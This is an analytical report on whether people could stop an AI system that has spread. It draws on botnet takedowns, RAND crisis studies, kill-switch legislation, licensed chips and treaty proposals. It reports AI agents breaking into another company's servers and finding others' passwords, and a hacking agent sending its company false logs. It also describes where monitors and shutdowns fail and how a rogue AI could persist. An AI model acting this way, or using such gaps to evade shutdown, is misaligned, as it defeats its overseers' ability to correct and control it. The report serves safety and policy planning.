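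A company could prevent distillation almost entirely by keeping its best model for itself or a few trusted customers, but it would lose sales that it needs to pay for the next model. Rivals might also discover the same methods on their own. Still, restricting the model would delay them more than releasing it and trying to filter its users.

Open-weight developers might also stop releasing their models' weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, then said it would eventually release open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models. Baidu, by contrast, made its ERNIE 4.5 model open after DeepSeek's success with R1. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that the Chinese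 government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

If Beijing did this, it could delay the spread of future abilities considerably, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It wouldn't affect the models people have already downloaded. Anyone with enough chips can train those further, as Anysphere did when it turned a Moonshot model into Composer 2.

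## Past takedowns and crisis studies of stopping a system that has spread

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI from thousands of machines that belong to other people. AI companies are building emergency brakes, but Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The closest evidence comes from campaigns against malicious software and Bitcoin mining, and from studies in which researchers and officials worked through an imagined AI crisis.

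### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. The infected computers formed a botnet, a group of machines controlled by whoever infected them. Every day, each machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names (the names people type to reach a website) and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

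Microsoft, security firms, academics and domain name registries formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. The operators soon made the job harder. A version from February 2009 drew on more than 50,000 names a day across 110 endings such as .com and .de, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). The Rendon Group's report *Conficker Working Group* (2011) says the defenders had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries before the new lists came into use on 1 April.

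Some national registries refused to block anything without a court order, and even a day's wait could leave that day's names unblocked. If each of 110 registries had an independent 99% chance of blocking its share of the names on a given day, all of them would succeed on only one day in three. But a single gap mattered less than before, because each machine tried only part of the larger pool of names.

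The group mostly succeeded in cutting off the operators, but small mistakes on two occasions in March let them update nearly a million machines, which they used to sell fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought it, according to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. The operators later abandoned the botnet.

Cleaning the infected computers went much worse. About seven million were infected in October 2009, and more than five million still were in January 2011, when Chapman (2011) reported on the group's work in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*. Nearly a million remained infected in 2014. The number therefore halved about every 21 months, though this rate is rough because researchers count infections by internet address and one computer can appear under several.

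Many owners had never installed Microsoft's fix, and people with counterfeit copies of Windows couldn't get it. Conficker also blocked security updates. Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect. People seemed to clean infected computers even more slowly than they replaced old ones running Windows XP.

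Copies of a large AI model that are running should be easier to remove than Conficker was. Each running copy of Kimi K3 uses at least eight expensive chips, and a company is much more likely to notice that than a family is to notice a worm on its home computer. The number of stored copies of the weights is more likely to fall slowly, as Conficker infections did, because files sitting on a disk don't disturb anyone.

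An AI would be harder to deal with than Conficker in another way, because a complete copy of the model could keep working towards its goal without orders from anyone. Conficker did little once it lost contact with its operators, so the defenders could make it mostly harmless without cleaning any of the infected machines.

### Emotet

Emotet spread through spam emails and gave criminals a way into the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including Canada and Ukraine, took over the servers that controlled it, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The takeover followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). It covered at least 700 servers, according to Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021).

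On 25 April, the police went further than Conficker's opponents had by using Emotet's own servers to uninstall it from all infected computers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet.

Emotet came back on 14 November, less than seven months later. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* reports about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries after its return. That is about 8% of the pre-takedown total of 1.6 million.

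Emotet returned with the help of another botnet, Trickbot, which had survived its own takedown. Companies had disabled 94% of Trickbot's core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues found more than 140,000 Trickbot victims over the next 11 months. They then saw Trickbot spreading Emotet.

The police had removed the running copies of Emotet, but some people who had the software and a reason to use it again remained. Similarly, anyone who had kept an AI model's stolen weights could rent chips and start a copy again. The model would take longer than Emotet to return to a large scale, because far fewer machines could run it.

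The operation was still useful because it kept Emotet out of action for almost ten months, longer than most measured lags between leading AI developers and their followers.

### Sending a stop command

In April 2011, the US Justice Department took down Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. Under court orders, investigators seized five control servers and 29 domain names and set up a server of their own. When an infected computer contacted the new server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped the malicious program. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, but it then contacted the server and received the same command.

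Within about ten days, daily requests from infected computers in the United States fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. Some of the computers that no longer sent requests were still infected, because the program had been stopped but not removed. But the criminals had lost control, and owners and antivirus companies had time to remove the program.

Every copy of Coreflood took commands from a few servers, so the defenders needed to control only those servers. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, but an AI running from its own weights on someone else's machine would have no reason to obey a stop command.

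A stop command worked less well against Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices with no central server. In late 2023, someone whose identity remains unconfirmed sent out a program that replaced Mozi on infected devices and shut it down. Almost two years later, *MoZombie*, a study by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, compared with roughly 17,000 in an earlier study covering 2022.

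Mozi has survived even though its makers no longer maintain it, because each infected device can pass on the whole program and many of the devices never get security updates. As in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the number of infected devices depends on how many are cleaned and how many are newly infected. A small AI model on cheap home devices could be just as persistent. A model that needs data-centre chips couldn't rely on neglected machines in the same way.

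### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin's hardware needs are closer to those of a large AI model. Its network depends on miners, people who run specialised computers to process payments and earn new coins. A typical mining machine in 2021 drew about 3 kilowatts, and the server for one copy of K3 draws about as much as four or five of them. A warehouse full of either would be hard to hide from an electricity company.

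In May 2021, China's government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provinces began closing sites. China had nearly half of the world's mining power at the time. By early July, the network's total computing power had fallen by about half, but it had returned to its May level by December.

Bitcoin kept working throughout. Payments slowed at first, until the software automatically made the mining puzzles 28% easier to suit the smaller network. Owners shipped machines to countries including the United States and Kazakhstan. Some mining in China continued or resumed in secret. University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share of mining fell to zero in July and August, then returned to about a fifth by September. The zero may partly reflect miners hiding their locations.

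The government had to control only the large mining sites in its own country, and it closed most of them. It couldn't stop the network because other countries allowed mining and miners could make money there. An AI under a similar ban could keep running if even one country with suitable chips allowed it.

However, this ban on Bitcoin mining applied in only one country, and few foreign governments thought mining was an emergency. Other governments might refuse to host an AI, but only if they believed it threatened them too.

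### RAND's study of a worldwide rogue AI

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied a much more extreme case. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and that it poses an imminent threat to people everywhere and to the US government. Vermeer examines whether the United States could stop it quickly, without waiting for other countries, by using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, or specialised AI tools.

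Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because each option has to work worldwide. The study therefore doesn't test the easier case of an AI running at a few identifiable sites.

#### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. This would produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

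Buildings weaken the pulse. One with metal siding and no windows would reduce it tenfold, leaving 50 volts in the same antenna. Large data centres may be among the better protected buildings, but nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to them without setting one off.

One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

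150 million × 10% ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The tenth is only an illustration, since nobody knows where the AI would be. The explosions would also have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

For this option to work, the pulses would have to do enough damage through the walls of real buildings, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. The damage would have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, who also need electricity and computers. Other nuclear powers would have to accept that they weren't under attack, even though the launches would look just like a first strike. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would be met and concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option.

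If people knew which data centres the AI was using, they would need far fewer explosions. But Vermeer points out that they could then cut the power to those data centres instead.

#### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet is meant to prevent an AI from copying itself to more machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

1. **Withdraw the routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew this information at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

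2. **Turn off the naming system.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the naming system the easiest of the three to shut down, but other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would work for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed and do without names.

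3. **Disconnect the cables.** More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private cables and satellites would carry some of the rest, and Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown isn't feasible.

A partial shutdown would slow the copying of a large model much more than it would slow messages between copies. At 10 megabits a second, K3's weights would take more than 14 days to transfer, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown would therefore be of some use against an AI that has only just begun to spread.

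Shutting down the internet wouldn't delete existing copies of the system. People would have to find and remove them without the internet to help organise the search. Hospitals, banks and power companies would be cut off too.

#### AI tools that fight the rogue AI

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto its machines and use up the computing power. They would have to break into computers and adapt as the AI fought back. Ideally they would also have an off switch, though the rogue AI might find and use it.

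Large models might be particularly vulnerable to programs that occupy memory. K3 barely fits in the memory of the smallest machine that can run it, so a program that occupied a third of that memory would leave too little room to load it. A smaller model could still run on the same machine.

A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to beat an opponent that was adapting to it while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts that it could do both, because limits strict enough to keep it safe might also make it lose. But it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could get.

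Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a global pulse or internet shutdown, both of which have known problems, but the tools don't exist yet. Companies could at least test them on isolated networks, whereas nobody can safely rehearse a global pulse or shutdown.

#### How much the study supports

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't reliably stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't calculate how likely each option is to succeed.

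The study's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions that the AI can act in the physical world and keep going without human maintenance, and that there is no time to begin negotiating with other countries. An AI with these abilities would be much harder to stop than the agents in any experiment so far. The study is strong evidence that people should act before such a situation arises, but weak evidence that shutting down a few data centres early wouldn't prevent it.

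Vermeer takes a more hopeful view in a later essay with Heitzenrater, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent*, about defending important systems before an AI attacks them. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and computation, so safeguards built on those limits wouldn't depend on people outthinking it. A response, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect against open-weight models and people who misuse AI. That would be a considerable advantage over a shutdown, which has to reach every copy.

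### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each two-hour run had different participants, with 50 people across the four runs.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
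|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they didn't communicate with anyone.

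#### Why it mattered who was responsible

In the first turn, participants wanted to respond very differently depending on who they thought had attacked.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
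| A rogue AI | Work with China quickly to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly prepare for war with China while asking for its help in shutting down networks. A wrong guess could therefore waste time and also turn a necessary partner into an enemy.

Participants also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and essential services, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could isolate suspect data centres before it knew who was behind an attack, and doing so is close to the local shutdown that Vermeer's study leaves out.

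The July 2026 incident supports the exercise's emphasis on identifying the attacker. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, two days longer than the exercise allowed.

#### What participants lacked

Many participants said that if a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn, it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They identified several things they would have needed beforehand:

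- People and tools to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies
- A list of the most vulnerable systems, and a way to turn off particular ones without turning off everything
- Ways to attack the AI, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulses
- Communications that the AI couldn't have compromised
- Backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care
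- A prepared channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought people might have to destroy machines the AI could use, while others worried that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found some of the same gaps outside the exercise. They report that governments and companies have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, lack an agreed list of warning signs, and rely mainly on AI developers to notice problems. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance who must be told about an incident and practise responding, and that governments keep better track of computing power. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains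 control of many resources before anyone detects it.

#### What a role-play can show

A role-play can reveal decisions that people haven't prepared for. Before the exercise, a government might have planned separately for a Chinese cyberattack and a rogue AI without noticing that the two plans conflict. All four groups ran into this problem, so it probably didn't come from one unusual set of participants.

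A role-play can't show how likely a shutdown is to work. RAND's designers decided how far the AI had spread, and participants never found out whether cutting off a data centre would have stopped it. Participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were judging the scenario RAND gave them. The report might have been much more optimistic if the agents had still been on a few dozen rented servers.

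Only the last run consisted entirely of current or former government participants. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the report summarises discussions without counting how many people supported each view. Vermeer is an author of both this report and the study of pulses and internet shutdowns, so the two aren't fully independent.

### Comparing the takedowns with the crisis studies

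The takedowns show what defenders achieved against real software, but none of that software could plan like a capable AI. Crisis studies include plans for stopping a capable AI, which nobody had to carry out. The takedowns and the studies point to different problems with speed, coordination and cost.

#### Speed

Past takedowns were slow by the standards of an AI emergency. The main defenders against Conficker agreed on a joint plan at a meeting in February 2009, more than ten weeks after the worm first appeared. Emotet's takedown took two years to prepare. In Palisade's demonstration, by contrast, a model spread to three prepared machines in less than three hours.

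Defenders would probably move faster if they thought millions of lives were at risk. The Conficker group showed this on a small scale when it organised a response across more than 100 countries in under three weeks. But the RAND exercise suggests that urgency wouldn't remove every delay, since officials would still want to know who was attacking before choosing a response. In July 2026, OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its agents, even though it could act alone.

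#### Coordination between owners

Vermeer's options are extreme largely because the United States has to act alone. The Conficker and Emotet operations are evidence that companies and governments can cooperate, including across borders. They also show where cooperation fails: some registries wanted court orders, contact details were out of date, and much of the work depended on volunteers who happened to know each other.

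For an AI that needs data-centre chips, defenders might have to persuade a few dozen cloud companies instead of millions of computer owners. This is a smaller task than the Conficker group faced, at least until the AI reaches a country that won't help. Bitcoin's recovery suggests that one or two such countries could be enough to undo a shutdown elsewhere.

#### The cost of cutting shared systems

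The people who fought Conficker limited disruption to other internet users by blocking only the domain names that the worm would use and checking that none belonged to a real website. Nobody had to turn off the internet, but the work was tedious and the worm's operators could keep adding names.

Vermeer's pulses and internet shutdown don't require anyone to know where the AI is, but they would do enormous damage to people who had nothing to do with it. A government would hesitate to use them until it was nearly certain of the danger, which would give the AI more time to spread.

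How much disruption a targeted shutdown causes depends on how precisely people can locate the copies. If a cloud company knows which servers are running the AI, it can turn those off, and its other customers may hardly notice. If it knows only the building, it has to disconnect every customer served from there. If people know only the country, the options begin to resemble those Vermeer describes.

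## Laws, chips and treaties meant to keep a shutdown possible

The companies and officials who fought Conficker had to organise after the worm had spread. Governments, companies and campaigners now want to settle in advance who can order an AI to stop and how to carry out the order. Most of their proposals would work reasonably well against one company running one closed model, but much less well once many organisations hold equally capable models, some of them abroad and some with weights that anyone can download.

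### What companies can stop by themselves

A company that controls the servers can usually act fastest. Michael Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of worldwide shutdowns, calls a local cut-off "technically trivial" because staff can literally unplug a cable. He thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

OpenAI's 30-minute rule relies on staff to pause an activity. Axios reports that the company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without a human decision. Automatic shutdowns would work only if monitoring detected the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never.

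Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. A customer can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. Salesforce says the block works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of an agent that relies on those credentials, but OpenAI's agents found other people's passwords in July. An AI running from its own copy of the weights also wouldn't need Salesforce credentials to keep running.

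Each of these tools stops only the systems of the company that uses it. The campaign group ControlAI says in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's AI might need hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act.

Vermeer points out that companies also have little reason to use a shutdown switch, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. This problem gets worse as more developers catch up, because a company can't expect its customers to wait for it to come back when they can move to an equally capable rival.

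### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains one.
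- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who runs or provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off one user or all users, and shut the system down completely. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version.

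Companies would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

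Once the department decided such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need a court's approval. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check this, inspecting the site if necessary. Investigators would need the weights, but keeping them would let somebody restart the model later.

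The department could fine companies up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to disobey. The larger maximum fine equals the daily revenue of a company that earns $7.3 billion a year from its model.

#### Downloaded weights and foreign operators

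The bill would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. It wouldn't cover a business that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff, because that business doesn't offer the model to anyone else. A cloud company that hosts K3 for customers would be covered only if it earned $500 million a year from the model. The department could end much of the commercial use of an open-weight model, but it couldn't order everyone who has the file to delete it.

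The bill does not exempt foreign companies, and the department could investigate abroad where other laws allow. A foreign company with offices or customers in the United States might comply to protect its business there. A company with neither could ignore an American order, and the bill gives the department no way to switch off its servers.

The cost threshold would also become less useful over time. If training costs keep falling 3.6-fold a year, a model that takes $300 million of computing today will take about $83 million next year, and another developer could match it without meeting the bill's definition. The department would have to update its definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights. It could therefore widen the coverage, but it would still need to find the people it wanted to cover.

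#### Whether the bill would have applied in July

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. However, OpenAI did sell the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers. A clearer bill would explicitly cover unreleased models, since shutting one down before release is likely to delay rivals the most.

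In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whose party had just elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a US Senate bill, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch, but would leave the decision to use it with companies. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill without a vote. Any one senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul did. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's worry that a broad rule would reach search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought that would cause more delay.

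California is also working on a shutdown switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names a panel whose work includes advancing one.

### Carrying out an order

A law that authorizes someone to order a shutdown doesn't ensure that anyone can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI. It lists six steps people might take, from the most precise to the bluntest.

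| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the business using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials | The developer or a cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
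| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control, and a court order takes time |
| Order network companies to disconnect it | Many private companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the electricity | A utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the AI is also using computers abroad |

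Backup power is a practical problem for a shutdown. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supplies.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which a shutdown order could fail to reach the company that controls the AI. A medium-sized company licenses a closed model, trains it further for hacking and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the company false logs. The original developer has no control over the agent or its servers. The company does, but the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to it, because a medium-sized business is unlikely to earn $500 million from one system.

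To shut down an AI, officials would first need to know where it was running, which action would stop it with the least disruption and who could take that action. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that this person might not be the developer or owner. A government could prepare by keeping a current list of contacts at data centres and cloud companies. The list would be manageable for frontier models but never complete for a model that thousands of organisations have downloaded.

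### Chips that need a renewable licence

A government could instead control the chips, which every copy needs whoever owns the weights. In 2024, the Center for New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Other researchers made a similar proposal that year, and Slashdot and HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describe its main parts. A system of this kind could work as follows:

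1. The manufacturer adds a small secure processor to each AI chip. It stores a number unique to that chip and a key for checking the regulator's signature.
2. The regulator signs a digital certificate for the chip, with an expiry date and perhaps limits on what the owner may do with it.
3. The secure processor checks the signature and the date, and lets the chip run while the certificate is valid.
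4. The owner asks for a new certificate before the old one expires. If the regulator refuses, the chip stops or slows down on the expiry date.

The chip would shut down without receiving a stop command, so blocking its internet connection wouldn't keep it running. To prevent the shutdown, an AI that took over the machine would have to forge a signature or physically alter the chip, and the designers could make the chip disable itself if anyone tampered with it.

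The length of a chip's licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If licences last 30 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, a regulator that refused every renewal would stop half the chips in 15 days and all of them in 30. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each chip should need a new message every minute. Withholding the messages would stop an AI almost immediately, but a two-minute fault in the message system would stop every user's chips.

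Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. For that many chips, monthly licences would require about six renewals a second, while the one-minute system would require about 260,000 messages a second.

Licences would still work after a model's weights had spread, which is their main advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act. But a licence doesn't show which model a chip is running. A rogue AI that rented a server from a cloud company would be using a licensed chip. Unless the regulator could find that server, it would have to refuse renewals for many innocent customers as well to stop the AI.

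#### Chips that people already own

Millions of AI chips are already in use without this kind of licence. Recent data-centre chips check that their internal software comes from the manufacturer, so a manufacturer might be able to add a basic licence through an update. But owners could refuse to install it, and a chip designed without protection against its owner would be easier to tamper with. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but the Center for New American Security thinks they need hardening against determined attackers.

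To cover the rest, governments would have to find existing chips and then inspect them, buy them back or move them to supervised sites. They could start with the large cloud companies, which own most of them. Waiting for old chips to wear out would take much longer. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about 9.3 million of the 15.7 million would still work after five years. That would be enough to run about 290,000 copies of K3, at 32 chips per copy.

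New chips would soon greatly outnumber the unlicensed ones. This would help against an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing to train a successor, but much less against one that needed only a few servers to survive.

Other countries would need to take part too, because people can already run K3 on Huawei's chips, and an American regulator couldn't make Huawei add an American licence. The Center for a New American Security says countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all those chips contain the mechanism.

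Decentralised training creates another gap by making large training runs harder to recognise. A regulator that watches for clusters of thousands of chips would miss a run like Covenant-72B, whose participants could each join with as few as eight. Per-chip licences would still apply to those participants, but the regulator would have to combine records from many owners to see that they were training one model. Licences for data-centre chips wouldn't cover the home graphics cards that made up most of the machines in Pluralis Research's run. These runs are still far smaller than frontier ones, so the gap matters more for training modest models than a superintelligence.

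### An international off switch

A country that stops its own developers remains exposed to developers in other countries. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline is a blunt version of the objection that superintelligences built in the United States would still overtake a country with its own switch.

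Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, propose an international version in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Their "Off Switch" consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Governments would build it first and later use it to jointly halt frontier AI. The institute's draft treaty, also from 2025, gives the United States and China the leading role.

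The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require countries to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Those limits are low enough to cover much of what a rogue AI would need. The 32 H100s that ran Hyperstack's copy of K3 would exceed the monitoring limit, and Grok 4's training used about 500 times the permitted computing. Covenant-72B's training, however, used only about half the permitted amount.

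A single eight-chip H100 machine is below the draft treaty's monitoring limit, and INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 14 such machines at once. Inspectors would have to recognise that separately owned machines were working together. The draft also restricts research that would make the treaty harder to verify, presumably including better methods of decentralised training.

This proposal is the most complete answer to the spread of capability, because it covers every developer in the countries that join. It is also the hardest to achieve, because rival governments would have to let each other check their data centres, and enough countries would have to join that no major chip owner stayed outside. A treaty would make existing open-weight models harder to run but wouldn't delete them.

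### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival countries to restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that a government would see another country's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to its own survival. It could sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every government expected this, they argue, none would try to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

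Deterrence of this kind doesn't require trust, and it suits conditions where a few countries train frontier models at very large sites. It becomes harder as computing spreads out. If a developer combined Epoch AI's plan for a 23-site training run with Google's newer training method, an attacker would have to disable most of the sites to stop the run.

Each of the 23 sites would still use about 430 megawatts, so an attacker could find them. But bombing sites across a whole country would look much more like starting a war than damaging one building would, so a threat to do it would be less believable. Hackers could perhaps reach all the sites at once through the software that coordinates them.

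The number of developers matters even more than the number of sites. A government can watch and threaten one leading project, but by April 2026 at least eight developers in two countries had matched the capability that o3 had reached a year earlier. Sabotage also comes too late once a model is finished and its weights have spread. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise part of this problem, because their strategy also calls for governments to track AI chips and secure model weights to keep them from terrorists.

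### Why a pause could become less stable

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very capable AI, argues that if governments agreed to stop training more powerful models, the pause would become less stable over time as more parties acquired the chips and methods to break it.

Suppose each party able to train a dangerous model has an independent 2% chance of breaking the agreement in any year.

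| Parties able to break the pause | Chance it lasts one year | Chance it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 30 | 55% | 5% |

With 30 parties instead of three, the pause would be as likely to last five years only if each party's yearly risk of breaking it fell to about 0.2%. More parties also mean more sites to inspect and more rivals to suspect of cheating. A government that expects another to break the agreement soon may break it first.

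A long pause could also raise the reward for breaking it. If people kept buying chips and publishing better methods, a party that cheated after five years could train a far stronger model than it could have at the start, and might finish before others could react.

How quickly more parties can afford a dangerous training run depends on what the agreement covers. At Pilz and colleagues' historical rates, the cost of such a run falls tenfold in 1.8 years. If the agreement stopped research on methods but chips kept improving, the same drop would take about 6.6 years. Limiting chip production as well could slow it further.

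Forethought's argument is therefore strongest against a pause that bans only large training runs, and it supports the broader restrictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. The table also exaggerates the problem by treating governments' decisions as independent. Successful inspections and quick penalties for the first government to cheat could make others less likely to do so. But the draft's restrictions would require governments to supervise ordinary research and manufacturing for years, which would create other dangers.

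### The dangers of a central switch

The US government has already ordered something close to a shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the order later that month.

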